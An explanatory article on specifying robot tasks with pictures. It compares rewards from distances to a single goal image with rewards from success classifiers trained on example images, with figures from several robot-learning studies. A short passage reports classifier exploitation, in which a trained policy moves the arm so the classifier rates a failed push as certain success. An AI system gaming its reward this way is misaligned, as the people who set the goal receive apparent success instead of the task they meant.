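# Success classifiers trained on example images compared with distances to one goal image

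## Telling a machine what to achieve with pictures

A robot that works from a camera needs a measure of how well it is doing. Engineers usually write that measure as a program, but for many household and factory tasks, the program is much harder to write than the task is to describe. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a person show the desired result in pictures. One way is to give the robot a goal image, a single picture of the finished scene, and reward it for bringing its camera view closer to that picture. Another is to collect several pictures of the finished task, called success examples, and use them to train a success classifier, a model that takes any image and outputs the probability that the task is complete. The robot then earns reward for reaching states that the classifier rates as likely to be complete.

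Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a Sawyer robot arm on the simple task of pushing a mug onto a coaster. The robot learned from colour images of 84 by 84 pixels and had no other information, not even the angles of its own joints. The mug started in a different place each time, and a push counted as a success only if the mug ended up completely within the coaster.

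### Trial and error, or planning ahead

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network, takes the current image and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper to the left. A reward function assigns a number to the resulting state. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. More exactly, it seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The task, such as putting a mug on a coaster, affects this sum only through the rewards, so if the reward function is wrong, the algorithm will produce a policy that is good at the wrong task.

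Planning needs no practice on the task. The robot first learns a world model, which predicts what the camera will show after given actions, and it can learn this from recordings made for other purposes. The world model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) was trained on about 62 hours of robot video, with no information about which task the robot was attempting or whether it succeeded. When a person supplies a goal, a planner draws many random action sequences, runs each one through the world model and scores the predicted outcome. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this several times before choosing a plan. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, so that prediction errors do not build up unnoticed. With 800 sequences in each of ten rounds, *V-JEPA 2*'s planner took 16 seconds per action.

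Planners usually minimise a cost, while reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Either can be computed from a goal image or from a classifier trained on example images. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) used the same sort of planner with both kinds of cost. *WoVR+* (2026) instead trains a policy inside a learned world model, where an image classifier supplies the reward.

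### Why the reward is hard to program

If the robot had the coordinates of the mug and the coaster, one line of code could set the reward to 1 when their centres are within a centimetre of each other and 0 otherwise. But a camera supplies only brightness values, 21,168 of them in an 84 by 84 colour image, and no particular value always belongs to the mug. Other code must first find both objects, in changing light and with the arm sometimes in the way. Singh and colleagues point out that this defeats much of the purpose of learning from raw images, which was to avoid building a separate perception system by hand.

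Many earlier projects got around the problem with extra sensors, using thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened. With this approach, every new task needs new equipment. Better vision models have made the job easier but have not eliminated it. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the robot had to point its wrist camera so that a target object appeared prominently near the top centre of the image. To compute that reward, the researchers used an object detector and a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object. They added a colour mask for cases in which the detector found several candidates.

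Singh and colleagues also tested their robot on cloth, which, unlike a mug, has no fixed shape. The robot had to drape the cloth over a box. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that measured only the gripper's distance from its correct final position. With this reward, the gripper moved straight to that position, but the cloth did not cover the box.

People can judge such results at a glance, but a single run of reinforcement learning may produce tens or hundreds of thousands of states, too many for a person to judge. Pictures are a compromise in which a person judges a few states and a formula or a trained model extends the judgement to the rest.

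### What the person supplies

To make a goal image, the person puts the mug on the coaster, photographs the scene and moves the mug away. Software could compare the photograph with the current view pixel by pixel, but most recent systems compare embeddings. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, which is its embedding, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Researchers train encoders on large collections of images or video, hoping that two pictures with similar contents will end up close together in this space even where their individual pixels differ. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses an encoder that cuts an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers, for a total of 327,680, about twice as many as the image has pixel values.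 The goal distance reduces two such lists to one number, for instance the average squared difference between matching entries.

Specifying a new goal with an image takes one new photograph and doesn't require training a new reward model. Producing the photograph can take some work, though. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested a family of world models from Meta on a real arm, and made their goal images by running the robot through a predefined motion and placing the object in position by hand. Given one final image, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. For pick-and-place, *V-JEPA 2* had also supplied two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, object that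 access to a goal image is a strong assumption, and they let people draw the goal instead. They use the example of setting a dinner table, where taking the goal photograph can mean setting the table first.

Training a classifier requires more than one picture. The person photographs the mug on the coaster many times, preferably with the arm, the light and the mug's handle in different positions. Many methods also need pictures of failure, such as a mug at the edge of the table or half on the coaster. For each new image, the trained classifier outputs a probability of success between 0 and 1. Some systems use this probability, or its logarithm, directly as the reward. Others apply a cut-off. *PAKT* (2026), whose tasks include inserting computer memory modules, gives a reward of 1 when the probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

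The number of pictures needed varies enormously. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, typically collected 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for each task. Because a camera records many images per attempt, this took only about ten attempts by remote control, or around five minutes. For the mug, Singh and colleagues started with 80 success images and no failures. During training, which took about 90 minutes, their algorithm picked out 25 more images for a person to label as success or failure. By their account, an earlier method that used only success images needed around 50,000. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, needed only five images for a new arrangement of objects, but their classifier had already learned from 5,490 images covering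 122 other arrangements.

Luo and colleagues' classifiers were right on more than 95% of the images in their test sets. The effect of the remaining errors depends on whether they are false negatives or false positives. A false negative is a success that the classifier calls a failure. For example, the classifier might output 0.2 when the mug stands squarely on the coaster, because its handle is turned in a direction that none of the examples included. A goal distance can produce false negatives too, for example when the mug is in place but the arm has come to rest on the other side of the table. These errors withhold reward from a policy that has done the right thing, which can slow or stop learning. A false positive is a failed state that the classifier calls a success, such as an output of 0.9 when the mug stands beside the coaster and the gripper hides the gap from the camera. False positives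 reward failure, and a policy learns to return to states that are rewarded. The 95% figure is therefore only mildly reassuring, since it describes images that people collected, and a policy in training may reach quite different ones.

### Outcomes and demonstrations

Both kinds of picture show only an outcome, whereas a demonstration records the states and actions of a complete attempt, in which a person steers the arm by remote control or guides it through the push by hand. Xie and colleagues describe this as the difference between *what* success looks like and *how* to achieve it.

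Demonstrations take more effort and some skill, whereas almost anyone can put a mug on a coaster and take a picture. A picture of the outcome also leaves the method open. The robot may push the mug with the side of the gripper or drag it by the handle, and it may find a better way than its teacher would have shown it. But a robot judged only by the final picture isn't penalized for slamming the mug against a vase on the way, as long as the vase is still standing at the end.

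Success classifiers can be combined with human demonstrations. Luo and colleagues use a classifier for the reward, separately collect 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, and have a person occasionally take over the controls during training. The human data help the policy reach its first successes, which might otherwise take very long, and the classifier determines what counts as a success. The resulting policies succeeded in 100% of test trials on every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies that only imitated a comparable amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Practice with a reward evidently helped a great deal, at least where the researchers had taken care over the classifier and had a person ready to intervene.

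### Ambiguity and exploitation

With either method, the reward must still lead to what the person meant after a learning algorithm or planner has optimised it hard. A score can sort ordinary photographs correctly and still be a bad thing to maximise, because optimisation moves towards the highest score within reach, even if the images that get that score are unlike ordinary photographs.

Some failures occur because the pictures are ambiguous: they leave out something the person cares about or include something that does not matter. A photograph of a mug on a coaster also records the position of the arm, the shadows and the light from the window. These nuisance features can affect the distance to the goal image more than the mug does. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in nine simulated tasks. The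 researchers moved only the robot's hand 5 centimetres from its place in the goal image, and separately left only the object off target. The misplaced hand added 2.6 to 14 times as much to the goal distance as the misplaced object. A planner that minimises such a distance will position the arm before the mug. The planner failed in all 72 attempts at object tasks, even with an exact simulator in place of the world model. The embeddings contained the object's position, which a simple linear readout could recover, but a single goal image does not indicate that the object matters more than the arm.

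A goal image can just as easily leave things unspecified. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a common test of whether an agent can bring a room into a specified state, points out that an object outside the goal image could be anywhere out of view and still satisfy the goal. Depth can also be ambiguous, since a mug resting on a coaster looks much like a mug held just over it when seen from directly above.

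Other failures occur even though the pictures are clear enough, because the scorer gives wrong answers in states it has never seen. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned to move the arm in a way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object stayed off the marker. Anyone who had seen the success images would have called this a failure, but the classifier's training data contained no failures of that kind. This problem is called classifier exploitation, and it occurs because the reward favours states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

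Goal distances also become unreliable in unfamiliar states, but in a different way. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that, in the world model it studied, distance between embeddings reflects real progress only in a small region around the goal. Farther out, the planner gets stuck in regions where the cost is misleadingly low. Mylonas and Spyropoulos show this with a ball in a two-room maze. A ball just across the wall from the goal looks almost correctly placed, but it may have to take a long route through the only doorway. A planner using the plain distance succeeded in 6 of 25 cases when the start and goal were in different rooms.

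Ambiguity and scorer error can overlap. If the arm is on the left in all 80 success images, a classifier may learn to look for an arm on the left, and the examples do not rule that out. A person would not make this mistake, because people know what coasters are for. Part of what looks like scorer error is therefore information missing from the pictures, which human viewers supply without noticing. The two problems still need different fixes. Resolving ambiguity requires more information about what the person wants, which further training on the same pictures will not provide. Preventing exploitation of scorer errors requires correct scores in the states that the policy or planner actually reaches, most of which appear only once training or planning is under way.

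## Reward from the distance to one goal image

If each embedding has only two entries, say 0.2 and 0.7 for the current image and 0.5 and 0.3 for the goal image, the entries differ by 0.3 and 0.4. The Euclidean distance between the embeddings is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the reward is the negative of this distance, −0.5. The reward rises towards 0 as the scene comes to resemble the goal image, and reaches 0 only when the two embeddings are identical.

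A cruder scheme gives a reward of 1 when the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The robot receives nothing for getting halfway, so errors in the distance matter less when it is far from the goal, but a policy that starts with random movements may take very long to receive its first reward. The threshold is also hard to choose, because embeddings have no units and a cut-off of 0.1 does not correspond to any number of centimetres. Embeddings may also be too coarse for a threshold to identify success reliably. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used a linear readout to recover the position of a robot's hand from embeddings. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the hand had to finish within 2 centimetres of the right place. The readout was typically off by 3.2 centimetres for one world model and by 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres for three pretrained encoders.

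### Why not compare pixels

The simplest goal distance compares pixel brightness directly, without an encoder. With a white mug on a dark table, a push in the right direction lowers the distance as long as the mug partly overlaps its position in the goal image, because the overlap grows. Once the mug is more than its own width away, the overlap is gone. The pixels at its present position are too bright and those at its intended position are too dark, and roughly the same number are wrong whether the mug is 10 or 50 centimetres off. The reward is therefore flat and doesn't indicate which way to push. A cloud passing the window also changes every pixel, so the distance can change even when the mug hasn't moved.

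### Practising on imagined goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) replaced pixels with embeddings. In its method, called RIG, a robot first moves at random while its camera records images. The researchers used these images (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks) to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the embedding, and the other reconstructs the image from that list. The compressing network, used as the encoder, outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the embedding. These describe a bell curve, and training keeps each curve close to one standard bell curve. Random draws from the standard curve therefore mostly correspond to plausible scenes.

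The embedding e(s) of an image s is the list of means. With g as the goal image, the reward is

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference.

This reward has an interpretation in terms of probability. Write z for the goal embedding e(g) and σᵢ² for the variance that the encoder outputs for entry i of the current image. The log-probability of z under the current image's bell curves is then

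−½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − e(s)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

apart from a constant and a term that depends only on the variances. The sum is a squared distance in which each difference counts for more when the encoder is more certain of that entry. Statisticians call it a Mahalanobis distance. A robot that makes it small is seeking views under which the goal embedding is probable.

In a simulated pushing task, Nair and colleagues found that plain Euclidean distance, which weights all entries equally, worked much better as a reward than the weighted distance. They suspect the weighted distance did worse because dividing by very small variances makes some rewards extremely large. It did worse even though it follows more closely from the probabilistic interpretation, which gives a reason to expect distances in this latent space to be meaningful.

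The same formula works for every goal. RIG's policy takes embeddings of the current image and the goal as input, so a person can use any photograph of a reachable scene as the goal without further training. The robot can also practise without anyone arranging scenes, because the algorithm draws a random embedding from the bell curve before each attempt and treats it as the goal. Afterwards, the algorithm reuses the recorded movements by replacing the original goal with either another random draw or a state the robot reached later in the same attempt. Computing the new reward takes one subtraction, and each movement can train the policy for many goals.

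On a real Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach to a pictured position after 10,000 samples, about an hour of practice, and to push a puck after about 25,000. In 15 test pushes, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a baseline rewarded by pixel distance. The baseline's policy also took raw images as input, so the reward explains only part of the gap. In simulation, switching only the reward from embedding distance to pixel distance still slowed learning. An error of 4.5 centimetres is too large for precise placement, but the robot learned the task without a programmed reward or labels.

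As a policy improves, it reaches scenes that weren't in the encoder's training data, and the embeddings of these scenes can be arbitrary. Nair and colleagues therefore kept training the encoder on new images during practice, which helped.

### One planning step

Much of the work from 2026 keeps the distance but does not use a policy. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards or task labels. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and represents each image with 192 numbers. Because it is small and public, many researchers have used it to study the planning objective.

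A planning step starts with the encoder, which turns the current image into z₁ and the goal image into z_g. The planner then draws 300 random action sequences of 25 movements each, in five blocks of five. For every sequence, the predictor computes the embedding after the first block from z₁ and the actions in that block, the embedding after the second block from this result, and so on. The model never draws a picture of the predicted future. Only the last predicted embedding, ẑ, enters the cost:

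C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. In each round, it keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draws the next 300 with the same average and spread as those 30. After 30 rounds, it has scored 9,000 sequences. In Maes and colleagues' tests, planning took less than a second.

RIG uses reinforcement learning, which estimates the sum of future rewards, so its policy can learn to accept a worse distance now for a better one later. The planner has no such estimate and compares only where the robot would be after 25 movements.

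### Does the score pick good plans?

A planner's success rate depends on search and replanning as well as on the score. To separate these effects, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, took the action sequences that a planner had considered and ran each one in a simulator from the same starting state. They used two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, on four simulated tasks with 144 episodes each. In one task, PointMaze, a ball must roll through a U-shaped maze to a goal position. The figures below are percentages of episodes for JEPA-WM on PointMaze. The last three columns cover the candidate action sequences left in the final round of search when the planner plans only once.

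| Search | Success with replanning | Success with one plan | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds of 64 sequences | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| 30 rounds of 300 sequences | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

With the small search, the top-scored candidate did much better than a random one, though it often failed when another candidate would have reached the goal. With the large search, which the model's developers use, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate was no more likely to succeed than a random one. The score was still useful, because it had guided the 30 rounds of search that produced these candidates, all of which scored highly. The remaining differences between them were the ones the score measured worst.

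The fault could lie in the predictor or in the distance. To find out which, Zhang and Li encoded the image that each candidate actually led to and compared it with the goal image. They measured ranking error on a scale from 0, for always picking the best candidate, to 1, for picking at random. In PointMaze, using the real outcomes cut the error from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from bad predictions. In Push-T, where a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given pose, the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the choice among the final candidates would have been poor even with perfect predictions. The study covers two models in simulation and only the first decision of each episode.

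*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of search, which adjusts a plan step by step in whichever direction lowers the predicted distance. At 300 saved states in a simulated maze, the plan with the lowest predicted distance was the best of eight heavily optimised plans 12.0% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. With eight recorded action sequences, the figure was 27.0%. In a second measurement, at 720 states, the real distance to the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten adjustments. After ninety it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The later adjustments had mostly led to actions whose results the world model predicted too favourably.

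### Distant goals

Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the range over which embedding distance to a goal stays useful. The test compared the embeddings of known positions in TwoRoom, a simulated arena with a wall and one door. Positions less than 20 units apart had an average embedding distance of 15.9. The average rose to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. An agent can therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at such goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

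Sakib and colleagues tested the same concern using pairs of neighbouring states, one of them truly closer to the goal. They counted how often the closer state also had the smaller embedding distance. In a medium-sized maze, this happened 99% of the time one short move from the goal and 59% of the time six moves away, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell as quickly with raw pixels as with embeddings from V-JEPA 2, a large encoder trained on video. Stronger encoders therefore do not solve this problem, at least in mazes, where the similarity of two whole images has little to do with the walls between the positions they show.

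One remedy is to measure distance along a route. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* links embeddings from the training recordings to their nearest neighbours and adds up the lengths of the links on the shortest path to the goal. A ball just across the wall from its goal then counts as far away, because the path has to pass through the door. The encoder, predictor and search are unchanged. At the farthest goals tested, replacing Euclidean distance with path distance raised success from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must take up a given pose. With the simulator itself in place of the predictor, planning with Euclidean distance still reached only 19% of the farthest TwoRoom goals, while planning with path distance reached all of them. Quadrupling the number of candidates in the search raised success with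 Euclidean distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

The gain was smaller where the agent has to push something. In Push-T, success at the farthest goals rose from 13% to 28%. Sakib and colleagues retested the path cost and found that about two thirds of the links on its Push-T routes made the block jump by more than 15 pixels, which no push in the recordings had done. In their test with goals 150 steps away, the Euclidean cost succeeded in 5% of cases and the path cost in 11%. Their own planner, which keeps its routes mostly on movements from the recordings and aims at a point a few moves ahead, succeeded in 71%.

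Aiming at a nearby point helps for a reason that has nothing to do with bad embeddings. Getting to a distant goal may require first moving away from it. A robot whose gripper is on the wrong side of the mug has to draw back and go round before it can push. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that this can stop a planner whose predictions and search are both perfect. In their example, the agent moves along a curve through the points (s, s²), and the goal is the point at s = 2. The squared distance to the goal is

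(s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

At s = −1.5 the squared distance is 15.3. Along the route it rises to 18 at s = −1 and 20 at s = 0, then falls to 10 at s = 1 and 0 at the goal. Each action moves the agent forward by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead, so from −1.5 it can reach at most −0.875, where the squared distance is 18.7. Every forward step within reach scores worse than standing still, so the agent never moves. With a better world model, the planner would get the same predicted distances and make the same choice.

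Liu and colleagues instead search old recordings for a stretch that begins like the current scene and ends like the goal image, and give the planner an image from early in that stretch as its target. On four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, this raised average success from 9.2% to 59.8% with the same world model and search. Two rounds of search towards the nearby image did better than thirty towards the goal image on every task. In Push-T, all 89 successful runs temporarily retreated from the goal, while 100 of the 125 failures with the goal image as target came to a standstill.

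The planner by Sakib and colleagues needs to know in advance how many steps away the goal is, which may be unknown in practice. When they gave it a number that was wrong by a factor of two to three, its success rate in the medium-sized maze dropped from 80% to 11%. All these planners also depend on recordings that cover the way to the goal.

### Learning a better cost

Other fixes keep the single goal image as the target and learn a cost that falls with progress towards it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos train a small adapter network that transforms both embeddings before the subtraction, while the encoder and world model stay fixed. Practice starts close to the goal, where the plain distance works well enough for some attempts to succeed. From these successful runs, the adapter learns to give later images a lower cost than earlier ones. The starting positions then move farther from the goal, and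 the improved cost guides the next round of practice.

In 50 test cases per maze, success rose from 54% to 98% in a maze with two rooms and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. In the two-room maze, the planner solved 24 of the 25 cases with start and goal in different rooms, up from 6. Some of the improvement carried over to rooms with the wall and door in new places, where the cost ordered pairs of positions correctly 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%. But the two-room maze alone took 6,121 practice runs, and training required a record of which runs had succeeded. A simulator can record this automatically, but on a real robot a person or a success classifier would have to judge each run.

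Joyjeet Singh's version doesn't need such a signal. It learns to estimate how many steps separate two images, using pairs of frames from the same recording. In TwoRoom, this raised the success rate from 26% to 98% for goals 100 steps away. A second replacement cost function, which read the agent's position out of the embedding and measured straight-line distance, reached 88%. The learned cost function was less accurate about distance in space, but it took the wall into account, which straight-line distance does not. Its output was 24% higher on average for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room.

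The order reversed with the official LeWorldModel weights. Planning with the plain embedding distance reached 14% of the distant goals, compared with 34% for the learned cost and 70% for the position readout. The learned cost was first trained on embeddings of real images, but a planner scores predicted embeddings, which drift away from the real ones in that model. Adding predicted embeddings to the learned cost's training data did not close the gap. The evidence comes from one environment and four models, each trained only once.

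Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, change the encoder itself. They imagine an agent that pays 1 for every step on which it is not yet at the goal, and train the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the total it would pay. If s′ is the state that follows s in a recording, the distance should satisfy

‖e(s) − e(g)‖ ≈ 1 + γ‖e(s′) − e(g)‖,

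where γ discounts later steps as it does later rewards in reinforcement learning. The training loss weights its errors so that the estimate follows the quickest routes in the data.

In a task with a wall and a door, where the agent moved in small steps, success rose from 55% with a standard model to 63% with the new distance. A variant in which the distance between two states can differ by direction reached 71%. In random mazes, the standard model succeeded in 54% of cases, the new distance in 49% and the variant in 63%. The gains are modest. Training rarely samples pairs of states that are far apart, and the signal for them is weak, so Destrade and colleagues expect the learned distances to be least accurate for these pairs, where the plain distance also fails.

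A better ranking does not guarantee better control. Zhang and Li trained two scorers, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Each ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the embedding distance did but did not raise the planner's success rate.

Some methods train the model using knowledge of which parts of the state matter to the task. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reshapes the latent space so that distances follow those parts, such as an object's position and orientation, and reports more successes than with LeWorldModel. Hara and Suzuki train the encoder and predictor to preserve specifically the quantities in each task's success rule. Over 2,000 trials per task, success rose from 30.1% to about 35% in cube stacking and from 91.5% to 95% in Push-T. For stacking, the rule covers both the hand and the cube, and training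 on either one alone gave no significant gain. In both methods, the knowledge of what matters comes from the researchers' description of the task and is not contained in the goal image.

A cost learned only from the order or timing of images contains no information about which parts of the goal image matter to the task. Suppose the goal image is a photograph of a mug on its coaster, and the cost is the exact number of steps needed to reproduce it. If the mug were already on the coaster but the arm were ten steps from its position in the photograph, the cost would be ten. The planner would keep moving the arm, and more practice at reproducing photographs would only make it do so faster.

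## Reward from a success classifier trained once

To train a success classifier, a person labels images according to whether they show the task completed. A mug on its coaster gets the label "success" whether the arm is on the left, on the right or out of view, so the goal no longer includes everything in one photograph. The reinforcement learning course Stanford CS224R (2025) teaches the basic method, which is to collect examples of success and failure, train a classifier to tell them apart, and run reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. In the simplest version, the classifier does not change during reinforcement learning.

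### From labels to a probability

The classifier is a neural network that turns an image s into a single number f(s), called the logit. A logit can take any value, so a fixed formula converts it into a probability:

p(success | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s))).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. If the network gives an image a success probability of p, the image contributes −ln p when it is labelled a success and −ln(1 − p) when it is labelled a failure. An output of 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 for a success but 2.30 for a failure. After training, the researchers freeze the network, so its weights no longer change while the policy learns.

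### Three rewards from one probability

The reward can be the logarithm of the probability, the probability itself, or 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. With a threshold of 0.85, the three rewards compare as follows.

| Classifier output p | log p | p | 1 if p > 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | 1 |

As the classifier's output rises from 0.01 to 0.9, 87% of the gain in log p comes before the output reaches 0.5. The share is 55% for the plain probability and zero for the thresholded reward. The logarithm thus rewards progress most when the state is still far from success. It also magnifies differences that may mean nothing. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.001 both indicate near-certain failure, but their logarithms differ by 2.30, slightly more than those of 0.1 and 0.9.

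The plain probability can also reward a robot more for hovering than for finishing the task if an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds. A robot that hovers for 100 steps in a state rated 0.5 collects a discounted total of about 16 when γ is 0.97, while finishing the task gives a single reward of 0.9. Log p and a threshold both remove this incentive, because each extra step of hovering gives −0.69 with log p and 0 with a threshold. RLinf's *Reward Model Guide*, the manual of a software library for reinforcement learning, describes a hybrid in which probabilities below the threshold become 0 and higher ones keep their value.

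A thresholded reward still favours speed, because the discount makes a late success worth less. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.97 and ten actions per second when training a robot to insert a computer memory module. At the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds, the average for the policy that only imitated people, is worth 0.08, while a success after 4.8 seconds, the average for the policy trained with the classifier, is worth 0.23.

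### Before the first success

In the training data, a mug 30 centimetres from the coaster and a mug 10 centimetres from it are both labelled 0. The cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs 0 for both, so training does not make it score the nearer mug higher. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often rise smoothly anyway as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance. But this rise is a by-product of how the network generalises, and it may be weaker in a classifier that fits its labels better.

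Thresholding the classifier's output leaves the reward with no slope, so the policy gets no guidance until it happens to succeed, as with a thresholded goal distance. After the first success, the learning algorithm can assign value to earlier states. The state one step before success is worth γ, the state before that γ², and so on. Over time, the learned values come to rise towards success along routes that have worked.

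In HIL-SERL, a human-in-the-loop system by Luo and colleagues, people supply the early successes. The researchers trained policies on three tasks with the thresholded reward and different amounts of human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, no policy succeeded in any trial. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success was 48% for memory insertion, 0% for fitting a car dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The full system reached 100% on all three. The experiment varied the help but not the reward, so a smoother reward might have produced some of the same improvement.

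HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, published with the code, recommends letting the robot move randomly for 20 to 30 steps before a person guides the object close to the slot, where the policy can practise the insertion. It also recommends that, early in training, the person finish the task often enough for at least a third of the attempts to earn a reward.

### The choice of failures is part of the goal

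A classifier trained in this way estimates how common an image is among the success examples compared with the failure examples. Write p₊(s) for the density of image s in the success data, meaning roughly how often images like it occur there, and p₋(s) for its density in the failure data. If training uses equal numbers of both, the share of successes among images like s is

q(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s)).

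Suppose a fraction q of the training examples showing a given image are labeled as successes. If the classifier outputs g for that image, the average cross-entropy over those examples is −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g). Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives g = q, so the ideal output is the fraction of successes. If the training set has equal numbers of successes and failures, an image three times as common among successes as among failures has an ideal output of 0.75.

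If the training set has unequal numbers of successes and failures, each density counts in proportion to its number of images. With 200 successes and 1,000 failures, an image with the same density in both sets gets a success probability of 200/1,200, or 0.17. To pass a threshold of 0.85, an image's density among successes has to be about 28 times its density among failures, compared with about 6 times for balanced classes. Adding failures therefore lowers the classifier's success probabilities, and also trains it on more kinds of failure. Drawing equal numbers from each class during training would prevent the imbalance from lowering the probabilities.

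The formula contains the failures as well as the successes, so changing only the failures can change the goal. Suppose the coaster extends 2 centimetres beyond the mug on every side, and let x be the mug's distance to the right of the centre, in centimetres. In the success images, x follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In one set of failure images, the mug stands about 10 centimetres to the right, and in another it stands about 4 centimetres to the right, both with the same standard deviation. If the failures are centred on m, the formula for the bell curve gives the ideal logit

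f(x) = m(m − 2x) / 2.

This is zero at x = m/2, so the boundary between success and failure lies halfway between the two groups of images.

| Failure images centred on | Boundary | Output for a mug 3 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 cm | above 0.999 |
| 4 cm | 2 cm | 0.018 |

A mug 3 centimetres off centre hangs over the edge of the coaster, but the classifier trained with distant failures rates it as an almost certain success. The stricter classifier uses the same success images, and both classifiers are ideal for their data. The person who collected the distant failures specified a looser goal, probably without intending to.

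Failure images often clarify the goal when success images alone are ambiguous. For a task in which the robot plugs in a USB connector, HIL-SERL's walkthrough recommends including insertions into the wrong port as failures. Without them, the success images would also fit the goal of plugging the connector into any port. The boundary between success and failure can also depend on how the images are labeled. The instructions for WSRL, a reinforcement learning project that includes a peg-insertion task on a real arm, count a peg that is at least half inserted as a success and near-insertions as failures. HIL-SERL and *PAKT* label incomplete insertions of memory modules as failures, so a half-inserted part would earn full reward in WSRL but none in the other two projects.

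When neither set contains anything like the current image, both densities are close to zero and their ratio is practically undefined. The network still outputs a number, which depends on how it happens to generalise, and a policy can exploit a high one.

### How researchers build these classifiers

In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released software for training robots directly in the real world, including classifier rewards of the form log p. Using classifiers, their robot learned to route a cable into a clip and to move an object between two bins. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they wrote the reward by hand from the gripper's position, which is enough if the component doesn't slip. Each task started with 20 demonstrations, and the policies succeeded in all 100 trials. Training took 31 minutes for cable routing and 105 minutes for the bins, because there the robot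 also had to learn a second policy, with its own reward, for putting the object back.

HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, applies the approach to harder assembly tasks. To collect the classifier's data, a person steers the arm with a 3D mouse and presses a button while the task is complete. The software labels those images as successes and all others as failures. Each image is cropped to the relevant area and shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. A ResNet-10, a fairly small image network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, extracts features, and a two-layer network turns them into the logit. Training takes only 100 iterations. For some tasks, Luo and colleagues then recorded more examples of the false positives and false negatives they had noticed.

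The classifier's accuracy on test images varied little between tasks.

| Task | Cameras used by the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | two on the wrists | 97% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | two on the wrists, one at the side | 95% |
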